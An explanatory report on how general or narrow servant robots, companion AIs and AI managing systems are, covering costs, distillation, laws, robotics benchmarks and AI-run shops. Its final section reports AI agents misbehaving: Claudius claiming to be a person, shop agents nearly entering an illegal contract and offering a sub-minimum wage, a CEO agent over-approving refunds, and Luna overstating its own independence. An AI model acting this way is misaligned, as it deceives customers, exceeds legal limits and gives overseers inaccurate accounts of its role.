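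If a better general model comes out every six months and outperforms the old specialist, the maker has about 180 days to recover the cost of the specialist, which takes roughly 2,800 robots making 40 requests a day each. But if the maker can repeat its tuning on each new model for $30,000, about 280 robots are enough. Frequent releases therefore discourage expensive specialists built from scratch much more than cheap ones made from the latest general model.

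The maker should also compare its specialist with the cheapest general model that can do the job. If a small general model costs 0.6 cents a request, the specialist saves only a tenth of a cent per request and needs 300 million requests to pay for itself.

### Small specialists made from large generalists

Distillation is a common way to make a cheap specialist. It trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher:

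1. The developer collects many examples of the requests that the product will receive.
2. The teacher answers them.
3. The developer trains the student to give the same answers.
4. The product runs on the student alone.

In the classic version, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised in 2015, the student copies the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer. Asked how to clean a crystal glass, the teacher might give 80% to washing it by hand, 19% to the dishwasher and 1% to the oven. A student that copied only the top answer would not learn that the dishwasher is a much smaller mistake than the oven.

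A small model trained on a larger model's answers can be very good in a limited area. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model with 1.5 billion parameters that it had trained on answers from its large reasoning model, R1. The small model solved 28.9% of the problems in a mathematics contest, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved 9.3%. On graduate-level science questions it scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9%. Both models are now old, but the same approach helped NVIDIA's specialized programming model, which was trained on solutions that a general model had written.

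Developers who distill a large model into a smaller one have a reason to make it narrower. A small model has limited capacity, so a housekeeping model that uses little of it on tax law has more left for kitchens. Developers have a further reason to use a small model if a robot has to run it on its own computer. Drexler also lists distillation as one way to control an AI system, because it limits how much information the system contains.

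Still, the developer needs a general teacher first, and can keep using it for unfamiliar tasks. A robot might handle ordinary chores with the student and send unusual requests to the teacher over the internet. Its maker would get most of the savings, and the robot as a whole would stay general.

### An artificial economy of specialists

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialists would survive competition with a generalist. They built a small market in which AI agents bid for the right to act. All the agents in a market run on the same language model, whose parameters never change, but they have different instructions and, in some tests, different tools.

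Each agent has an activation condition, a fixed bid and some money. At every step, the agents whose conditions are met enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act gets the reward for the finished task.

Suppose one agent finds a company report, a second takes the sales figure from it and a third submits the answer. Their bids are 3, 5 and 6, and a correct answer earns 10:

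| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the report | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Takes out the figure | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Submits the answer | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The agent that finds the report never receives the reward itself, but it makes a profit because its work is useful to the next agent. Agents also pay rent, and the system replaces those that run out of money with altered versions of rich agents or corrected versions of failed ones. A new agent bids slightly more than its rivals the first time it is eligible, so it always gets one chance.

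The market's advantage over a single agent is less secure than the headline results suggest. In the test on financial research, each specialist could use only one of four tools. After training on 30 tasks, the market answered 60% of the test questions correctly, compared with 45% for a single agent with every tool, but there were only 20 questions, so the difference was three answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the market's best run reached 57.0%, ahead of the single agent's 51.9%, but its average was only 43.9%.

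Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with all four tools to the financial market. Its descendants multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, but soon only one generalist was left, while the specialists in company filings and web searches grew to roughly five to eight agents each. Qi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the agents' instructions. The filings specialist learned to check that it had the right company, document and financial year. The generalist collected general advice about the whole job, such as comparing sources and checking that the numbers were plausible, which gave it no particular advantage at any one step.

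The experiment is fairly good evidence that narrow instructions can help even when the underlying model is general. It provides little evidence on whether narrow models can compete, because the specialists' underlying models had the same abilities as the generalist's. A stronger model might also follow a long list of instructions without difficulty. The market as a whole could still do all the financial work, so its owner would have a broad system.

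Another of the tests, in scientific research, shows some movement in the opposite direction. The agent that carried out calculations gradually took on checks that a separate verifier used to make. One early success used ten steps and five kinds of agent, and a later one used three steps and three kinds. These were different problems, and another late success still used ten steps, but the change resembles the merging that Ngo predicts for efficient systems.

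### Boxing systems in

Developers may also choose narrow systems because they are safer. Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, gives three rules of thumb:

1. When people see an AI system do one task, they usually overestimate how well it would do related ones.
2. Most successful AI systems have a person somewhere in the loop, whose intelligence makes up for their faults.
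3. Unless developers carefully box in how a system is used, there will be a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix.

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the second rule, since it has a handle so that its owner can rescue it. Brooks also describes self-driving cars in San Francisco that got help from remote workers every couple of minutes. Users who don't know about the helpers will think the system is more capable than it is.

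The third rule explains why chess was a good problem for computers. Nothing unexpected can appear on a chessboard, but a road can have tornadoes, tumbleweed and sheets of polystyrene on it. Brooks therefore advises developers to limit what their products can do and where people use them. The maker of a servant robot might keep it away from stairs and stoves, and a firm might require approval when its managing system spends more than $500.

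This advice supports the second premise only for jobs that can be kept within narrow limits. Brooks says that human drivers deal with surprises by using abilities unrelated to driving, and that a system without such abilities has to be trained for each surprise separately. A home is also full of surprises, so builders of a robot that cares for a frail person there have to either make it more general or give it a much smaller job. Brooks bases some of his caution on the claim that language models can't reason at all, which is hard to reconcile with their recent results in mathematics. The advice doesn't depend on that claim, since a system that reasons well can still face a situation that nobody tested.

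Under some AI safety proposals, developers would build tools instead of independent agents. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that developers should avoid combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, because systems with all three pose the greatest danger. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions, with estimates of its own uncertainty, but wouldn't pursue goals.

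Neither proposal requires narrow systems. Bengio's system would need to know about nearly everything, and Aguirre's approach would allow a very general system with little autonomy. If developers followed these proposals, managing systems would change more than servant robots. A ministry could still use a broad adviser and leave the decisions to officials, but a servant robot has to act to do housework.

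### Servants instead of friends

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) objects to companion robots on ethical grounds. By "slaves" she means "servants you own", not people who are owned. Her definition of a robot includes digital assistants that listen and talk, so her argument also covers companions without bodies.

Her reasoning is roughly this:

1. People design robots and choose their goals, so people are responsible for what robots do.
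2. If people treat a robot as a person, they may blame it for its maker's or operator's decisions.
3. They may also give it time and affection that other people need.
4. So companies should build and sell robots as servants, and make sure that owners have no moral obligations towards them.

A robot shouldn't look human if its maker can avoid it. Its memory should be backed up elsewhere, so that in a fire nobody hesitates between saving a person and saving the robot. Owners should be able to see and change its program.

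Bryson admits that the balance could differ for lonely people, since isolated elderly people are healthier when they have a dog. Her worry about wasted time is also weaker if a companion helps its owner see friends more often.

Her argument is about a robot's role and does not limit the range of its abilities. She expects early uses to include supporting infirm people, minding and teaching children, and helping people with poor memories. A robot that did all of these would need to be fairly general. If companies followed her advice, they would build fewer artificial friends, but they might build very capable servants. She would also object to a managing system that took the blame for a government's decisions.

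### What the law limits

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between a model and the system that a company builds on it. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker sells it. A general-purpose AI system is built on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. A hotel's booking assistant could therefore contain a general-purpose model without being a general-purpose system.

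The Act gives the model's maker some duties because the model is general. Most duties for systems depend on their intended purpose, and uses such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits count as high-risk. A company that adapts a general system for a high-risk use can take on the duties of the system's provider. The maker of a shop agent therefore has a reason to exclude hiring from its product, even if the underlying model could do it. This makes the forecast less likely, because the high-risk list covers more of a manager's work than a cleaner's.

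California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, encourages narrowness more directly. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide and, at least every three hours, must remind users they know to be children to take a break. The law exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service. It also exempts video-game characters that can discuss only the game and can't talk about subjects such as mental health or self-harm, so a games company can avoid these duties by making its character narrower.

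China's rules on human-like AI services began as a draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025. The draft required services to watch for signs of emotional dependence and to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also barred companies from designing products to replace users' social lives.

These rules limit how companions treat people but mostly don't limit which subjects they discuss. A companion that follows all of them can still discuss pensions, poetry and cooking. Its maker may limit its subjects anyway, because each additional sensitive subject adds ways to break a rule.

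### Is a restricted product narrow?

Suppose a company sells a housekeeping robot that runs on a general model and refuses to do anything except housework. Whether it is narrow depends partly on how the company restricted it:

| Method | What the robot loses | How the maker could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to refuse other work | No underlying ability, and users may get round the instructions | Edit the instructions |
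| A separate filter on requests | No underlying ability, though the limit is harder to get round | Switch off the filter |
| No connection to other tools | The means to act, though it may still give advice | Connect the tools |
| Fine-tuning on housework | Possibly some skill at other work | Go back to the original model |
| Distillation into a small model | Probably much of its ability at other work | Install a larger model |

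For a family deciding what to buy, all five robots are narrow, because none of them will do the accounts. Someone worried about misuse should count a robot as general if only its instructions limit it, since a clever user might get it to do other work. The last column should also matter to a forecaster, because the maker could change those instructions overnight so that a housekeeping robot also did the accounts. A correct forecast would then become false without any advance in AI.

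So the second premise is more plausible as a claim about what deployed products do than about what their underlying models can do. Companies have many reasons to limit a product, but removing abilities from the model saves them money only when they need a smaller model and have enough customers to cover the cost of making it.

### Whether customers will accept the limit

The essay *No Service* argues that limits on household robots won't last, mainly because people who have used a smarter model will see the restricted one as a downgrade. The companies that make simple robots often make advanced models too, so they can raise the limit with a software update. The essay also predicts that families will stop seeing a difference between kinds of work. Children will ask the robot for help with homework while it mops, and the robot will gradually begin planning the week, watching the food supplies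 and deciding which of the family's orders were mistakes. The essay compares this robot to the steward of a great house, who was officially a servant but actually ran the household.

If this happened, a servant robot would become a small managing system, and the forecast would be wrong about the home. But *No Service* offers no data, and it ignores price when it claims that most users quickly move to the most capable model available. People have lived happily with narrow machines such as dishwashers. A family with a general assistant on its phones might not care whether the robot can help with homework too.

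Companies can also make money by keeping the limit, even when removing it would cost them nothing. In 1990 IBM sold a cheaper version of one of its laser printers, nearly identical to the standard model but deliberately slowed from ten pages a minute to five. The slow version let IBM sell to customers who wouldn't pay full price, without losing full-price sales. A robot maker could likewise sell a basic housekeeping robot and charge a monthly fee for the version that also plans meals and does the accounts. A rival could win customers by including those abilities for free, so the limit would be easier to maintain in a market with few sellers.

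Companion robots are probably the hardest to keep narrow. A cleaning robot that only cleans still gives its owner what they paid for. But if someone tells a companion about a frightening letter from the bank and it replies that it can only discuss hobbies, they have a much better reason to switch to another one.

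## How general servant robots and companions are now

Makers of household robots now often start from a foundation model, so the software starts out general. The robots can reliably do a much narrower range of tasks in a house, mostly because of physical limits rather than deliberate restrictions. Companions that only talk have different limits.

### From a picture to a movement

Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers start with a model that has learned from web images to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, usually steered by a person, so that it learns which movement followed which camera image.

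Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a VLA model that Physical Intelligence built to tidy homes. It works in a cycle:

1. The model receives camera images, the position of every joint and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen".
2. It produces a smaller instruction in words, such as "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller network attached to it, the action expert, turns the images and the smaller instruction into a short series of target positions called a chunk.
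4. Simple motor controllers move the joints towards these targets, taking a new one 50 times a second.

Each target has 18 or 19 numbers for two arms, two grippers, a lift and a wheeled base. The action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them in several passes, a method called flow matching. Suppose an elbow should be at 30° and the random starting value is 80°. Five equal corrections would take it to 70°, 60°, 50°, 40° and 30°. The network corrects the numbers for every joint at every moment in the chunk together, which keeps the movement smooth.

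### A slow planner and a fast controller

A large model may need many seconds to reason about what it sees, while a glass that slips off a kitchen counter hits the floor in less than half a second. Designers therefore often pair a slow general model, called System 2, that decides what to do with a fast controller, called System 1, that moves the robot. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Helix, a system from the robot company Figure, in which a slow model guides a controller that runs at 200 steps a second. In π0.5, a single model does both jobs but runs the planning step less often than the movement step.

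*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested several ways of pairing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with π0.5. The tests used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for robot arms, and a version of π0.5 with extra training on those tasks.

| Set-up | Success rate | Astra's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | – |
| Astra sets goals and π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 million |
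| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
| Astra checks π0.5's proposed movements, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
| Astra checks them two at a time, with notes from demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

A good plan did not help when nothing checked how π0.5 carried it out. The improvement came when Astra could accept, change or reject each movement before the robot made it. Even with these checks, π0.5, the fast model, can still choose most of the movements. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that in a similar arrangement, 85.6% of the control steps followed π0.5, and Astra generated or corrected the rest.

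The part of such a robot that recognises a plate and identifies the sink as the place for dirty ones is general, and could work in any body. The motor controllers and the meaning of each number in a target are specific to one machine. The action expert is in between, because it can learn from several robots at once. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tested a newer Physical Intelligence model on a pair of long, heavy arms without any recordings of those arms handling laundry. The model folded a T-shirt about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with the same arms.

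### What holds the robots back

Robots have far less training data than language models. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 750 million hours to read that much. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework, from about 100 homes. An hour of video holds more information than an hour of reading, but not two million times more. To make up for the shortage, they added web pictures, recordings of other robots and similar material, which made up 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training. A shortage of data can therefore lead developers to train a robot broadly even when they only want it to clean.

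Reaction time is another limit. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, about as long as a person takes to react to something they see. The model produces 50 movements at a time, one second's worth on most of its robots, and replans after 15 or 25. Astra is much slower. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that when Astra controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and a single attempt at handling an object took over an hour.

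A robot also has to carry a battery, and either carry its computer or depend on a connection to one elsewhere. The π0.7 model has about 5 billion parameters, which take up 10 gigabytes at two bytes each. It fits easily on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that has 128 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 130 watts. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each. Power is just as limited. Figure says the battery of its Figure 03 humanoid holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours and lasts five hours, an average of 460 watts for everything, including the motors. One H100, a common data-centre chip, can draw 700 watts.

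Google's first Gemini Robotics model avoided this problem by running its main part in a data centre and only a small part on the robot, with a total delay of about a quarter of a second. This works well unless the connection drops while the robot is doing a task.

Mistakes are more serious in a kitchen than in a chat window. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 30-step chore without a mistake only 74% of the time, so it needs to recover from errors. In simulation, it can keep trying. Allowing Astra ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo, to 81.9%. On real machines, repeated attempts overheated a robot hand to 62 °C and triggered safety stops. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real arms, but its unsafe movements damaged the equipment.

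Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, argues that unusual situations are less dangerous with household robots than with self-driving cars because the robots are lighter and slower. This is a good argument for a robot that picks up socks, but a much weaker one for a robot that helps a frail person out of bed, where a single fall could be fatal. A careful maker might leave that job out even if the robot almost always did it well.

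Hands are another problem. The skin of a human palm and fingers has about 17,000 touch sensors, whereas every arm in the π0.7 tests ended in a gripper with two parallel jaws. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine general models on a real two-armed robot and found that its gripper gave the same reading whether it was pinching the thin wall of a bowl or nothing. The only reliable way to check the grip was to try lifting the bowl, and the stronger models did this consistently.

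In another task, the robot had to stand up bottles that lay near the limit of its reach, with restrictions on how far its grippers could tilt. The models got a single bottle upright in only 6 of 180 attempts. A better model might find a way, but longer arms would probably help more. Sensors are improving, and Figure says the fingertips of its latest humanoid can feel a force of three grams.

### Learning from other robots

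Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 project led by Google DeepMind, was the best-known early test of whether general training helps robots. It pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. The researchers trained a model, RT-1-X, on part of these recordings and compared it with models built for particular robots.

RT-1-X succeeded about 50% more often on average than a laboratory's own method when the laboratory had little data. But when one robot already had plenty of data, RT-1-X did worse than a model of the same design trained on that robot alone. RT-2-X, which had 55 billion parameters instead of 35 million, matched or beat the single-robot models in those cases, so RT-1-X seems to have lacked capacity.

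Later results also favour training across robots. Black and colleagues found that π0.5 did significantly worse at household tasks when they removed recordings of other kinds of robot from its training data. Removing web data made no clear difference to those tasks, but it made the robot worse at following instructions about kinds of object it had never handled.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Black and colleagues report consistent success over ten trials of each task, though they gave credit for each step, so a robot that moved half the dishes scored about 50%.

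Their experiment in mock homes is better evidence of generality. They trained versions of the model on data from between 3 and 104 locations, keeping the amount of data the same. Performance generally improved with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 did about as well as a model that had trained in the test homes, so being in an unfamiliar home hardly put it at a disadvantage on these chores.

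A separate comparison in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) shows how much broad training can matter. Physical Intelligence's earlier model, π0, completed about 72% of its attempts at four tasks, which included cleaning a dish and folding shorts. Its success rate fell by about 14 percentage points with objects it had not seen before, while that of ACT, a method without π0's broad pretraining, fell from 48% to 5%. Broad training was not enough by itself, since two other broadly trained models completed only about 13% of their attempts even with familiar objects.

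By April 2026, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 could follow sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had not trained in. It also roughly matched specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, but the company needed those specialists first because some of π0.7's training data came from their attempts. A person could coach the robot in words to use an unfamiliar appliance. Ai and colleagues talked it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. They could then use such coaching to train the part that plans, so that the robot could do the task alone.

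These are a company's tests of its own products, and they cover tidying, cooking and laundry. Nobody asked the robots to bathe anyone.

Google has built its robot models on Gemini, its general model. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) uses the term "embodied reasoning" for the ability to recognize where real objects are and how they relate in space, and to use that information to guide a robot. Google reported that the first version reached a success rate of at least 70% on seven of eight short tasks after at most 100 demonstrations. Google tuned specialist versions for long, delicate jobs such as folding an origami fox or packing a lunchbox, and these succeeded 79% of the time on average.

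*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) added what Google calls motion transfer, which lets one robot reuse movements learned on another. A separate planning model in that generation could also search the web, for example to look up a city's rules for sorting rubbish. According to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), Gemini Robotics 2 followed in July 2026 with a promise of "whole-body intelligence".

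### A hundred simulated chores

The BEHAVIOR challenge is a broader test of housework, although it takes place in simulation. A robot has to move between rooms and handle several objects in the right order. The 2026 edition raised the number of tasks from 50 to 100 and cut the time limit for each task from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. The main score gives partial credit, and a score of 1 means that every goal was met.

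| System | Tasks | Partial-credit score | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 0.260 | – |
| 2026 second place | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University's system | 100 | 0.641 | 45.4% |
| One learned model, with Astra on some hard tasks | 100 | 0.446 | 27.3% |
| Astra with notes from demonstrations | 100 | – | 37% |

The top two rows show results on the organisers' private test, and the others show the teams' own evaluations. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed system and reports the result for Astra. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the Shanghai system, and *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the single learned model.

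The score more than doubled in a year, on twice as many tasks and with less time. But the challenge provides 200 human demonstrations of every task, and He and colleagues' system is told which task it is doing. It uses separate add-on parameters for groups of similar tasks and for picking up, putting down, opening and closing. Success on this test shows competence at a hundred familiar chores, which is broad but falls short of handling whatever a family asks. Even small changes can put a robot in situations outside its training. In seven of ten public test runs of one task, a bacon tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 cm lower than in every training demonstration.

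The Shanghai team also compared one shared model with versions tuned for particular tasks. On 50 of the tasks, the shared model scored 0.452 and the tuned versions scored 0.576. As in programming and medicine, a general model improved with extra training for a particular job.

Results were also very uneven between chores. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, π0.5 scored at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on eight. On 14 hard tasks, Astra scored 0.639 and π0.5 scored 0.108. Astra's breadth is expensive, though. Its run on all 100 tasks took an average of over 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task, including preparation, according to He and colleagues. That comes to about $70 a chore at the rough rate of a dollar per million tokens used in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*

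*WorldLeague* (2026) criticises tests organised around household activities because they make it unclear what a success shows about the robot. A failure can be unclear too, since a robot that doesn't deliver a cup might have lost its way, dropped the cup or misunderstood the request. *WorldLeague* instead groups its 60 simulated tasks by the physical abilities they need.

### A language model at the controls

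Astra can also control a robot without any model trained for movement. Zhang and colleagues had it choose where the robot's hands should go, while ordinary software calculated the joint angles. Across 2,100 simulated trials on RoboDojo, it succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the best of the 40 publicly listed robot models and 0.9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5.

The average hides very different strengths:

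| Task | Astra | Best robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59.3% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |

Astra did well when the hard part was understanding the request, but badly when the task needed precise handling. Unlike the robot models, it also received a written description of each task and how it was scored, which may partly explain its narrow overall lead.

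In the real world, one Astra model controlled eight different robots without training for any of them, although people wrote down facts such as the joint limits and camera positions. It could use every robot, but it couldn't do everything with any of them. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports 17 successes in 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects. One arm folded cloth in two of four attempts, a wheeled robot succeeded in 9 of 23 attempts to navigate and search, and three robots failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

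A robot's body affects how well it can do a task. When arranging flowers, a one-armed robot couldn't see the mouth of the vase past the flower it was holding and dropped it beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its wrist camera could see the vase, then put the flower in.

These abilities are improving quickly. Leet and colleagues found that the best scores on their six real tasks doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, reaching 45–48%. The scores included partial credit, and the models rarely finished a whole task within the 40-action limit. The trend can't continue for long on this test, because a score of 48% can double only once before nearing the maximum.

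### Robots that people can buy

The robots on sale are less general than the ones in laboratories, and most are vacuum cleaners. Roborock's Saros Z70, released in 2025, adds a folding arm that can move socks and other objects weighing up to 300 grams, but it is still a specialized machine with one extra function.

The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home, in October 2025. NEO cost $20,000, or $499 a month, and the first deliveries were planned for 2026. It was supposed to do some chores by itself. If it didn't know a chore, the owner could book a company employee to control it remotely while teaching it the chore. When a *Wall Street Journal* columnist tried NEO before the launch, an employee with a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every chore she saw. It still took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

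Remote operation makes it hard to say how general such a product is. A family might own a robot that can do almost any light housework, even though the AI can do only a few of those chores and a person operates the robot remotely for the rest. This is Brooks's rule about the hidden human in the loop. Remote operation reduces the family's privacy, but it also produces the recordings that the company needs to train the robot, so people should need to do fewer of the chores remotely if the training works.

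The company behind Memo, the espresso-making robot, collects data by paying people to do their own housework in gloves that match the robot's hands, so nobody has to steer a robot through each chore.

NEO's early limits are weak evidence for the forecast's second premise, because 1X was trying to make NEO do more and buyers clearly wanted that. A robot held back by a lack of data and good hands may stop being narrow once it has them, but one whose maker saw no use for more abilities could stay narrow indefinitely.

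### Companions that can talk about anything

A companion chatbot doesn't have to handle physical objects, so it gets most of the breadth of its language model immediately. Products such as Replika and Character.AI can discuss almost any subject, except where the maker or the law restricts it. Many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT for company, which have no separate companion model.

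Memory is a more serious limit for a companion than for most software, because a friend is supposed to remember. A language model can take in only a certain amount of text at once. Someone who exchanges 5,000 words a day with a companion would fill a limit of 200,000 tokens in about a month. Developers usually get around this with notes:

1. After a conversation, the model picks out facts worth keeping, such as "hospital appointment on the 14th".
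2. The software stores them outside the model.
3. When the owner writes again, the software looks for notes related to the new message and adds them to what the model reads.

If the owner writes "I'm dreading Thursday", the search may not connect this with the note about the appointment. The companion will then ask what is happening on Thursday, because even a model with general ability can't use a note it never receives.

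A companion's abilities beyond talking depend on its tools. Amazon's Alexa+, which the company announced in 2025, can order groceries, book a restaurant, call a car and switch on the lights. The tabletop robot ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, reminds older people to take their medicine, starts conversations and sets up video calls with relatives. Some companion robots do much less and still have loyal owners. Paro, a robot seal that care homes use for people with dementia, responds to touch and sound but can't talk.

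| Companion | Conversation | Action through software | Physical action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paro | None | None | Moves its own body |
| Chatbot without tools | Almost any subject | None | None |
| ElliQ | Many subjects | Reminders, calls, messages | Turns its head |
| Alexa+ | Many subjects | Orders, bookings, home devices | Only through connected appliances |

A body doesn't necessarily make a companion more capable or more independent. Moxie, a $799 robot for children, relied on a language model in a data centre to talk. When its maker ran out of money in December 2024, the company warned parents that the robots would stop working, although nothing was wrong with the machines themselves.

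Suppose an elderly man tells his companion, a chatbot, that he has dropped his heart pills under the bed. The chatbot can explain what the pills do and warn him not to take two later to catch up. With the right tools, it can also phone his daughter or order more pills, but it can't reach under the bed. It could still be as general as a system that runs a ministry if only mental tasks are counted.

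## How general managing systems are now

Nobody has yet put an AI system in charge of a ministry, but AI agents have run several small shops since 2025. Running a shop involves enough different kinds of work to be a fair test of how general an agent is.

### A fridge in an office

Most of these experiments come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents. In *Project Vend*, Andon and Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, looked for products on the web, wrote to suppliers, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. Andon's staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and secretly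 acted as the wholesaler.

Claudius could take on many kinds of task but often did them badly. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, and it started taking pre-orders after an employee suggested the idea. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to bear the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. When someone pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, it agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but brought them back within days. Between 31 March and 1 April, it also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer.

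Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes how the shop did with newer versions of Claude and better tools, including customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. Weekly losses mostly disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a fixed procedure that required Claudius to look up the real cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Nobody trained a model specifically for shopkeeping in either phase, so the improvement came from better general models, instructions and software.

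Anthropic added two more agents. One was a chief executive called Seymour Cash, meant to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. The other new agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and stress balls. It was more successful, partly because its job was clearly separate from selling food and drinks.

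The agents still failed to detect when a decision was beyond their competence. An engineer proposed a contract for onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

Customers who wanted to cause trouble did much more damage. Futurism describes a version in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom that started with $1,000 and went broke buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. The report found that the agents used tools and handled small tasks well, but struggled with long-term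 planning and judgement.

### A boutique and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), it signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month, then gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices, customers and suppliers, while human attendants greet people and fill the shelves. Luna got the shop, Andon Market, ready to open but failed to schedule any staff for the first day, SFist (2026) reported.

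Five months later the shop had $60,000 left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers there on a sunny afternoon and wrote that sales were far below the cost of running the model. The rent may matter as much as that cost. If it comes out of the same $100,000, five months of rent would be $37,500, nearly all of the $40,000 that is gone. Andon's founders have said they don't expect the shop to make much money.

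People disagree about who really runs the shop. In August, Luna decided to fire an employee for being late, leaving the shop floor and charging snacks to the store's credit card. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, dismisses the shop as marketing for Andon Labs, and the SFGate reporter says that humans still have to approve Luna's decisions. Luna writes in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna called itself the de facto chief executive and described this board as advisers at Andon Labs. These statements are weak evidence because a language model is describing its own independence. A clerk, whose account is better evidence, said it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept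 a checklist, though he also called Luna a decent manager.

Andon's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. According to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, Mona turned down applicants with doctorates because they had too little experience with coffee, and hired two baristas.

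Mona then made mistakes that a teenager with a summer job would probably avoid. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches.

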